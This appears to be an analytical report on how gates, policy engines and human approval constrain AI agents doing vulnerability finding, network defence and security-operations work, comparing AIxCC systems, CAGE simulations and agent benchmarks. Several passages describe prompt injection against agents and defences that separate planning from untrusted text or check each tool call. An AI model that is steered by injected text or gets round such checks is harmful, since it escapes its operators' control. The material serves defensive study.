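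Flaws that make a program hang are even harder to separate because their reports look nearly identical. One PDFBox harness led to six planted flaws, four that caused hangs and two that used up memory. Once a fuzzer found an easy way to trigger a hang, it kept hitting the same problem and could not reach the flaws behind it. Zhang and colleagues note that no finalist tried temporarily patching the first flaw so that the search could continue.

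Better engineering could prevent most of these errors without weakening the gate. A team can add replays, run several sanitizers or compare crashes more finely. But this takes a lot of work because each project has its own exceptions. No team had tried using a model to find and handle them. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many valid findings the systems discarded in total, so readers can't calculate the false rejection rate.

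### Work that a gate rules out

A check that relies on proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) can't show that a static-analysis report is false. Trail of Bits, whose system relied on such a check, gave only one verdict in the final, while systems that let a model decide could judge all 13 reports.

| System | What decided the verdict | Verdicts submitted | Correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugBuster | A model, with PoVs as a fallback | 13 | 10 | 9.7 |
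| Atlantis | A matching PoV | 8 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Buttercup | A matching PoV | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Atlantis was right in 75 percent of its verdicts and BugBuster in 77 percent. In this small sample, requiring a PoV reduced the number of verdicts without making them more accurate. Few points depended on this task, so giving fewer verdicts hardly affected the competition. It could matter more to a company that has thousands of static-analysis warnings and mainly wants to know which ones it can ignore.

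A PoV requirement also rules out repairs of flaws that are easy to recognise but hard to trigger. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for previously unknown flaws, three of which came without a PoV. The competition would have produced about a quarter fewer of these patches if every team had required a PoV.

Theori's RoboDuck had a looser rule that let it submit a limited number of patches without a PoV, and only 20 of its 63 patches (31.7 percent) were correct. Buttercup, which always required a PoV, submitted 24 patches, of which 19 were correct. Their patch scores were almost the same, at 101.6 points for RoboDuck and 100.9 for Buttercup, but a maintainer would have had to reject 43 of RoboDuck's patches and only five of Buttercup's.

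RoboDuck's poor accuracy also put it in third place, 8.7 points behind Buttercup. Without the accuracy penalties, RoboDuck would have had 227.0 points and Buttercup 220.0. The penalties would have had to be less than about 45 percent of their actual size for RoboDuck to finish second, so a slightly milder scoring formula would not have changed the ranking.

The looser rule accounts for only some of RoboDuck's errors. Poor removal of duplicates probably explains most of its wrong patches, and 38 percent of its PoVs also failed. The three correct patches that Team Atlanta credits to Theori's rule could have earned 9 to 18 points at the standard rates, while RoboDuck's errors lost it 16.3 in total. A team could plausibly keep the rule and avoid most of the penalty by sorting its patches better.

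### Why the final scores can't settle the question

The seven designs' scores depend partly on which systems kept running, so the highest-scoring design did not necessarily have the best balance of freedom and control. For each design, the table shows the main technical failure that Zhang and colleagues describe and the score lost to accuracy penalties. It excludes duplicate patches.

| System | Final score | Lost to penalties | Correct patches | Main technical failure |
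|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 0.4 | 31 of 37 | Did no work on the Apache POI challenges |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 0.6 | 19 of 24 | Largely stopped scoring after the third of seven phases |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 16.3 | 20 of 63 | Largely stopped scoring after the fourth phase |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 14 of 60 | None described |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 of 11 | Wrong model budget, among other faults |
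| BugBuster | 105.0 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 | A submission bug lost most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 1 of 3 | Its main scheduling machine ran out of memory |

Wireshark probably filled the disks of Buttercup and RoboDuck. Its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each once built, or roughly a terabyte in total. Lacrosse failed for a different reason, after producing more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw.

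BugBuster's total score is an especially misleading guide to whether it gave its model too small a role. It used the model for little more than writing seeds, yet it earned 70.1 points for PoVs, more than any system except Atlantis. It earned only 14.2 points for patches, and a fault in the code that submitted them explains much of that result.

Simpler systems were not reliably more stable. According to Chin and colleagues, RoboDuck ran from a single container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run), while Atlantis had at least nine and Artiphishell had 53. Yet RoboDuck stopped scoring, and Atlantis scored in every phase. Georgia Tech (2026), where many of Team Atlanta's members are based, concludes that reliability matters as much as intelligence.

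Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. Atlantis built most of its lead in the last five phases, when many rivals were doing worse than those basic methods should have done. Its victory is strong evidence that its design could work, but does little to show that its many specialised components were necessary.

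The logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Each team chose which records to send to the organisers, so a missing patch could mean that the model failed, the gate rejected its work or the machine stopped. Distinguishing them would require an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and keeps everything else the same. AIxCC did not include any, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of their study because of the cost.

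### Later experiments

Some researchers have since tried to compare individual parts, but the PatchIsland experiments show how hard this is. RoboDuck's patcher, separated from the rest of its system, repaired only 16 of 92 flaws. In the competition, RoboDuck had submitted 20 correct patches, even though it first had to find the flaws itself and stopped scoring partway through. Separating the patcher probably damaged it, so its low score is not a fair measure of the design.

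OSS-CRS should make such comparisons easier, but when Chin and colleagues published it in March 2026, they had not yet measured whether combinations of systems worked better than single ones.

A more useful ablation comes from Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*. Their new system searches for flaws in C and C++ programs and imposes quite a few process limits on its models:

1. An agent divides the program into at most five features for each harness, such as reading one part of an image file, and ranks them by risk.
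2. Another agent examines the functions one at a time and describes anything suspicious.
3. A verifier, which is also a model, checks each suspicion and dismisses those it considers certainly false.
4. For the remaining suspicions, an agent writes scripts that generate inputs. One fuzzer alters its failed attempts while another searches the program more widely.
5. After several failures, the agent can trace which functions ran and where the program left the intended route.

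The researchers tested the system on the 40 C flaws from the AIxCC final, then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Flaws found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 36 |
| Without the wider fuzzer | 35 |
| Without the verifier | 30 |
| Without the division into features | 29 |
| Without tools for observing the running program | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer that works on each suspicion | 19 |

They also gave the flaws to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, allowing up to two hours of human guidance on each, and it found 26. The restricted system did much better than the free agent in this experiment, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for patches.

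The difference between the two tasks may explain this. A patching agent starts with a crash, which shows roughly where to look. An agent searching a large program has far more code to examine. Sheng and colleagues observe that models given several functions at once tend to focus on some and overlook others. Making the model examine one function at a time limits its freedom, but it overlooks less code.

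Much of the benefit came from saving time. Without the division into features, a successful search of a whole program took 48 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the full system, and more searches reached their time limit. Without the verifier, the system produced suspicions faster than it could test them. A larger budget might therefore reduce the advantage of both the division and the verifier.

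A system can also limit the harm from a false rejection. The verifier dismissed more than 900 suspicions, including one that was real, but the system used the dismissed suspicions to write seeds for the wider fuzzer, which found the flaw. In another case the verifier may have done lasting harm, because the version without it found a shadowsocks-libev flaw that the full system missed. Sheng and colleagues think another flaw blocked the full system from reaching it.

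The largest drop in the table is hard to interpret because the fuzzer that works on each suspicion also tests whether the agent's own inputs crash the program. Removing it probably disabled more than fuzzing. In Zhang and colleagues' test, plain fuzzers found 30 of the same 40 flaws, but with much more computing time. This suggests that 19 is a poor estimate of what the system could achieve without its models' inputs.

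The experiment was also easier than the competition in some ways. Sheng and colleagues gave their system the right harness and sanitizer for each flaw, which removed one cause of false rejection in the final. Several team members had competed on the same flaws with the first version of FuzzingBrain, so they already knew what kinds of problem the new version would face.

The result for the observation tools is more persuasive. The full system found nine of the 12 flaws that the researchers had picked out as especially hard, but it found only one without the tools that show what happens as the program runs. The nine included the two curl flaws that no finalist had triggered, which cost $111 and $130 in model charges to find. Claude Code found neither of those two. At least for flaws like these, a strong model still benefits from conventional tools that show where an attempt went wrong.

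The system spent $379 without finding the systemd flaw, which causes a crash only on the second run. Sheng and colleagues count a flaw as a vulnerability only if the same input crashes the program every time, so their definition would exclude this one even if the model had found it. Changing the gate could solve that problem, but giving the model more freedom wouldn't.

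## What limits cost in defending a live network

Researchers can compare bug-finding systems by counting the flaws they trigger. Network defence has no such count, because nobody can rerun a real intrusion to see how a different response would have turned out. Most researchers therefore test defenders in simulation, where they can repeat an intrusion and always know which machines the intruder controls.

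The CAGE challenges are public competitions run by the Technical Cooperation Program, an international defence research partnership. Entrants build a defender for a network simulated in CybORG, an open-source simulator. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the challenges aim to encourage research on reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns over many simulated turns to favour actions that lead to better scores.

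### One turn in the simulator

The CAGE 2 challenge has 13 machines in three groups: user, enterprise and operational. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder that starts on one user machine and follows one of two scripts. B-line heads straight for the operational server, while Meander searches each part of the network before moving on. The defender chooses from 145 actions, most of which apply one kind of step to one machine.

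*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) describes the order of play. A turn might go like this:

1. The intruder breaks into a second user machine and gains ordinary access.
2. The defender receives alerts about suspicious activity, but not the intruder's position or plans.
3. The defender chooses Remove, which throws out an intruder who has only ordinary access. If the intruder already had administrator rights, the defender would need Restore, the only defensive action that costs points.
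4. The simulator deducts points for each machine on which the intruder has administrator rights, and more for important machines.

The best possible score is zero. CAGE 4 is larger, with five defenders that each see only part of the network and simulated staff trying to work. The defenders lose points when staff can't work or reach a service, whether the intruder or a defender's excessive response caused the problem.

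### Language models and trained defenders

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested both kinds of defender in CAGE 4 against several scripted intruders. A team of five defenders running GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 points. A team trained by reinforcement learning, based on a leading entry called KEEP, averaged −493 and chose its actions about 100 times faster.

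The gap is too large to be explained by luck, even though each test covered only two games of 500 turns. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that KEEP's average over 100 games had a standard error of about 6 points. That implies a standard error of roughly 45 points over two games, far smaller than the gap of more than 2,000 points.

However, the result is weak evidence about current models. The language-model team's score comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Castro and colleagues also left the scoring rules out of the prompt because they wanted the models to reason as they would on a real network. They also warned in the prompt that Restore disrupts users, and the model whose choices they examined avoided using it. Against an intruder that concentrated on damaging services, the GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than no defence. Castro and colleagues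 think this is partly because the score mostly measures lost service, not how much of the network the intruder controls.

Martinez and colleagues gave the language model a much smaller role. During training, it occasionally looked at situations where the intrusion had just spread and recommended one of three or four kinds of action for each affected machine. If the trained defender chose a recommended action, it earned a bonus of at most 0.01 points. The researchers then discarded the model, so it had no part in defending the network afterwards. The final scores are averages over 20 games for each training run:

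| Challenge and intruder | Reinforcement learning alone | With the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice mainly made training faster. In CAGE 2 against Meander, the advised defender was 41 points ahead after 100,000 turns of practice but less than 2 points ahead after 300,000. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to prepare for training in another simulator by turning descriptions of how attackers and defenders behave into numerical rewards. In both designs, a mistake by the model can make the trained defender worse, but the model can't order an action on the network.

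### Unfamiliar intruders and networks

A trained defender can do well against the intruders it practised on but badly against a slight variation of them. One CAGE 2 entry, from a team at Cardiff, had separate experts for the intruders B-line and Meander and chose between the experts during the game. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that when Meander moved more slowly than usual, the entry chose the B-line expert and did very badly. Practising against a wider range of intruders seems to help, since in the same study a defender trained on both intruders did slightly better against Meander than one trained on Meander alone.

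The CAGE 4 results conflict. Castro and colleagues' trained team scored about the same against every intruder, including the one that concentrated on damaging services. Rice and colleagues also wrote an intruder of this kind, and against it KEEP's losses rose about sixfold, from −187 to −1,116. The losses of H-MARL Expert, the other leading defender, rose from −136 to −843. Their intruder was also more aggressive in other ways. It gained administrator rights sooner and kept returning to machines it already controlled, so any defender would probably have suffered some of the extra loss. Nobody retrained KEEP against the new intruder to find out how much.

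There is less evidence about unfamiliar networks. KEEP's published training code uses a single network layout. When Rice and colleagues tried new layouts in one training run, the defender scored worse at first but finished 70 points better. Repeated training runs differed by as much as 127 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Castro and colleagues hope that language models will adapt to new networks without retraining, but they tested theirs only in CAGE 4.

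### What the action list and the score leave out

In CAGE 4, a defender can monitor or analyse machines, set up decoys, remove malicious processes, restore machines, and block or allow traffic between zones. It can't disable a single account, reset a password or repair the flaw that let the intruder in.

On a real network, an agent limited to this list of actions might correctly work out that an intruder was using a stolen password. It would then have to choose between restoring the machine, after which the intruder could log in again, and blocking the zone, which would cut off everyone there. A stronger model would face the same choice. The CAGE studies don't show how much the limited list weakens the defence, because none of them gave the same model a longer one.

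The list also affects the score in ways that have little to do with security. An action in CAGE 4 can take several turns, and the simulator silently discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy. If the discarded order was a Restore, the team still loses a point. The penalty tables in the challenge's instructions omit the one for Restore, and the information the simulator officially gives defenders doesn't show whether they are busy.

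KEEP and H-MARL Expert check for this themselves. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check, its score fell by about 100 points per game. The penalty for using Restore also accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. One set of hand-written rules chose the right machine to restore 65 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for KEEP, but scored 333 points worse because it kept sending orders to busy defenders. Most of that gap disappeared when the rules were changed to send no new order until the defender had finished. CAGE 4 scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a defender reasons.

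Simulation leaves out other parts of the job. The scripted intruders don't change tactics when they meet resistance, and the defender receives only a small penalty when an intruder quietly copies files without disrupting anyone. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a response policy trained by reinforcement learning on a live network.

An alternative is to test language models on records of real or realistic incidents. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent that plans a response without the simplified model of the network that reinforcement learning needs. Its recovery times were 23 percent shorter than those of leading general models. This may show what an agent can do with fewer constraints, but the comparison did not include a trained defender. According to the paper, more realistic estimates of how long each action takes are also needed.

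### What rules cost a general agent

Researchers have measured more directly how much rules hinder agents that do office work. They give an agent a set of ordinary tasks, add rules about which tools it can use, and count how many tasks it still completes. AgentDojo, a common benchmark, has 97 such tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat.

Like defensive agents, these agents are exposed to prompt injection because they read text that attackers can write. A limit enforced by separate software still applies even if an injection succeeds.

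CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps the model that plans the work away from this text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to isolate every laptop that today's alerts link to ransomware:

1. A planning model sees the request but not the alerts. It writes a short program that fetches the alerts, extracts the laptops' names and isolates each one.
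2. A second model reads the alerts and extracts the names. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tracks where every value came from and checks the security rules before each tool call.

A misleading alert could still put the wrong laptop on the list, but it couldn't make the agent do something outside the program, such as change the firewall. However, the planning model has to anticipate every step, so the approach suits a prepared response better than an investigation, where an analyst often has to see the result of one search before choosing the next.

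CaMeL completed 77 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger drop on industrial tasks shared among several agents. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The researchers had set no security rules, so the drop came from separating planning from reading. Better models seem to plan around the separation more easily, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

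*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a single agent choose its steps as it goes and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule might allow the agent to send messages, but only to one named person. Any call that matches no rule is blocked. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. An SMT solver checks each revision. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any that add permissions need approval.

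Shi and colleagues report that Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unrestricted agent, and that only 6 percent of revisions needed approval. However, in their main test they automatically approved every request for more permissions. A careful reviewer would take time and sometimes refuse, so in practice tasks could take longer and fewer could be completed.

Later designs vary widely in how much they reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done. An agent using it completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than an agent with no rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two stricter policies on AgentDojo. One restricts how the agent can use data according to where it came from. The other labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and applies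 those labels to anything the agent derives from it.

| Design | Tasks completed by the comparison agent | Tasks completed under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sapien | – | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 |
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% |
| Policy based on the source of data | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Policy based on labels | 83.7% | 33.2% |

The tests used different models, and the comparison agent in the last two rows already had AgentDojo's built-in defence, so small differences between rows mean little. But the last policy prevented more than half of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete, while Sapien's rules prevented almost none. How many tasks are lost clearly depends on which rules a designer chooses, so knowing that a policy engine makes the decisions doesn't help much in predicting how useful the agent will be.

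More detailed rules can let an agent do more. A system that can only allow or forbid a whole tool may block all email because some messages would be dangerous, while Sapien can allow email to particular recipients. Sapien's rules still block valid work when the model that writes them does not anticipate a way of doing the task or leaves out a tool the agent needs to read data.

How much the rules restrict an agent also depends on what they replace. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared agents by how often they had to ask a person for approval. The basic agent asked before every consequential action, while agents with rules about the flow of data asked only when an action failed a check. The rules reduced requests without reducing the number of completed tasks. A policy engine could therefore give an agent more freedom where a security team now approves every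 containment action by hand.

None of these benchmarks involves containing an intruder. A containment agent needs only a few tools, which should make its rules easier to write, but blocking an action could do much more harm during an intrusion than in a test about booking travel.

### The telecoms platform's results

In the security platform for a 5G core, a policy engine decides which containment actions run. The platform's builders report that it cut both the average time to detect an incident and the average time to respond by about 40 percent. InfoQ also reports that the platform has written more than 80 detection rules on its own.

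Writing a detection rule now takes a person about 15 minutes instead of three hours. This twelvefold reduction applies only to writing rules, so it doesn't mean the security team can shrink by the same factor. The engineers also have new work, maintaining the safety policy and checking samples of the agents' output.

The extra rules may matter more than the time saved, because they could let the operator detect more kinds of attack. At the old rate, 80 rules would have taken 240 hours to write, but according to InfoQ nobody would have written them. The article doesn't give the number of real attacks the new rules caught or the number of false alarms they raised, and readers would need both to judge the benefit.

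The operator measured these results using its own incident records and an internal benchmark. It compared the platform with its previous system on the same classes of incident. The two systems differ in several ways, so some of the improvement could come from the new platform's conventional anomaly detector. The article doesn't give the number of incidents or say what share of containment actions ran automatically, went to a person or were rejected. According to CNCF, the platform records those shares, so the operator could publish them.

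It is also unclear how widely the platform was in use. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at Orange, wrote both accounts of it. In the account CNCF published in June 2026, he described the platform as still in development, with a rollout under way, and faster detection and response as a goal. In the InfoQ account, he wrote that it was in production and had met that goal. The results may come from an early part of the rollout.

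No published comparison shows how often the platform's policy engine blocks or delays correct actions. The operator could estimate this by having analysts review a sample of the actions that the engine rejected or sent to a person and count how many would have been right.

### An agent that can only read

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months with a university security team and built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. The agent can call only a fixed set of read-only tools, so a bad investigation wastes time but changes nothing on the network. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts.

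The analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91 percent of their reports, but agreed with its verdict on only 67 percent of the alerts. The agent judged 38 alerts harmless and recommended no action on them. On 34 of the other 70, analysts deleted its recommendation and took no action, in two cases because someone had already dealt with the problem. Had the agent acted alone, it might have taken dozens of actions that the analysts considered unnecessary.

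Many of these disagreements arose because the agent lacked local knowledge. It was unsure about 15 alerts for one kind of encrypted tunnel, which can look suspicious. The analysts closed them as harmless because they knew that students often set up such tunnels. Giving the agent more actions to choose from wouldn't have helped here, and might have made its uncertainty more harmful.

On 12 alerts, the fixed tools failed to identify a device or user or to find other evidence, so an analyst had to fill the gap by hand. Each analyst could still adapt the agent by rewriting its instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports, without giving it any power to change the network. When analysts used instructions they had written themselves, a typical report kept 98 percent of the agent's draft, compared with 70 percent under the original instructions. More enthusiastic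 analysts may have been more likely to write their own, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30 to 50 percent of their time. The estimate is weak because it relies on the analysts' guesses about how long the work took without the agent. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and there was no control group.

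### Trials of security assistants

The most rigorous trial, Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent being tested. The agent sorts emails that staff have reported as suspicious. Bono randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups. One worked without the agent, and another saw its verdicts and reasons. The third worked through the emails in the agent's order, with the most suspicious first, but didn't know an AI had sorted them.

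Analysts with the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure fell to 3.1. More than three-quarters of the gain came from letting the agent close the emails it judged harmless, so no analyst had to read them. The result therefore measures both what an organisation gains by removing a human check and how much the agent helps analysts.

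Removing the check could also let more malicious emails through. The agent made no mistakes on the original sample of 93 emails, so Bono added artificial mistakes to test how analysts would react. With these included, analysts alone caught 79 percent of the malicious emails, and analysts working with the agent caught 70 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the agent's speed did not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

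The trial also measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Analysts who saw the agent wrongly call a malicious email harmless missed the email 46 percent of the time, while analysts without the agent missed the same kind of email 17 percent of the time. This is direct evidence for the automation bias that critics of human approval describe, although the trial found no similar effect when the agent wrongly called an email malicious.

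Bono argues that analysts should therefore stop reviewing emails the agent considers harmless. The same figures support a different conclusion. Suppose the agent calls 100 emails harmless and is wrong about five of them:

| Who reviews the 100 emails | Malicious emails caught, out of 5 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | About 3 | About 13 |
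| Analysts who don't see it | About 4 | About 33 |

Reviewing every email would take up much of the time the agent saves. A team could instead review a small sample with the agent's verdicts hidden, to help estimate how often the agent misses something.

Evidence from outside the vendors is harder to find. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* reports that analysts were 22 to 29 percent more accurate with the help of an agent from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC* adds that the 148 participants worked 45 to 61 percent faster with the agent. It calls the study independent, but the alliance is an industry association and tested only Dropzone's product. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that the alerts were simulated.

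Microsoft has also studied customers' live operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that organisations took about 30 percent less time to resolve incidents after adopting Security Copilot, but couldn't rule out other causes, such as other security improvements made at the same time.

All these trials tested help with investigation, and none let an agent contain an intruder. Researchers could test containment by randomly assigning similar incidents to an agent that acts within written rules or to one that waits for approval, then comparing how far each intrusion spread and how much legitimate work each response interrupted.
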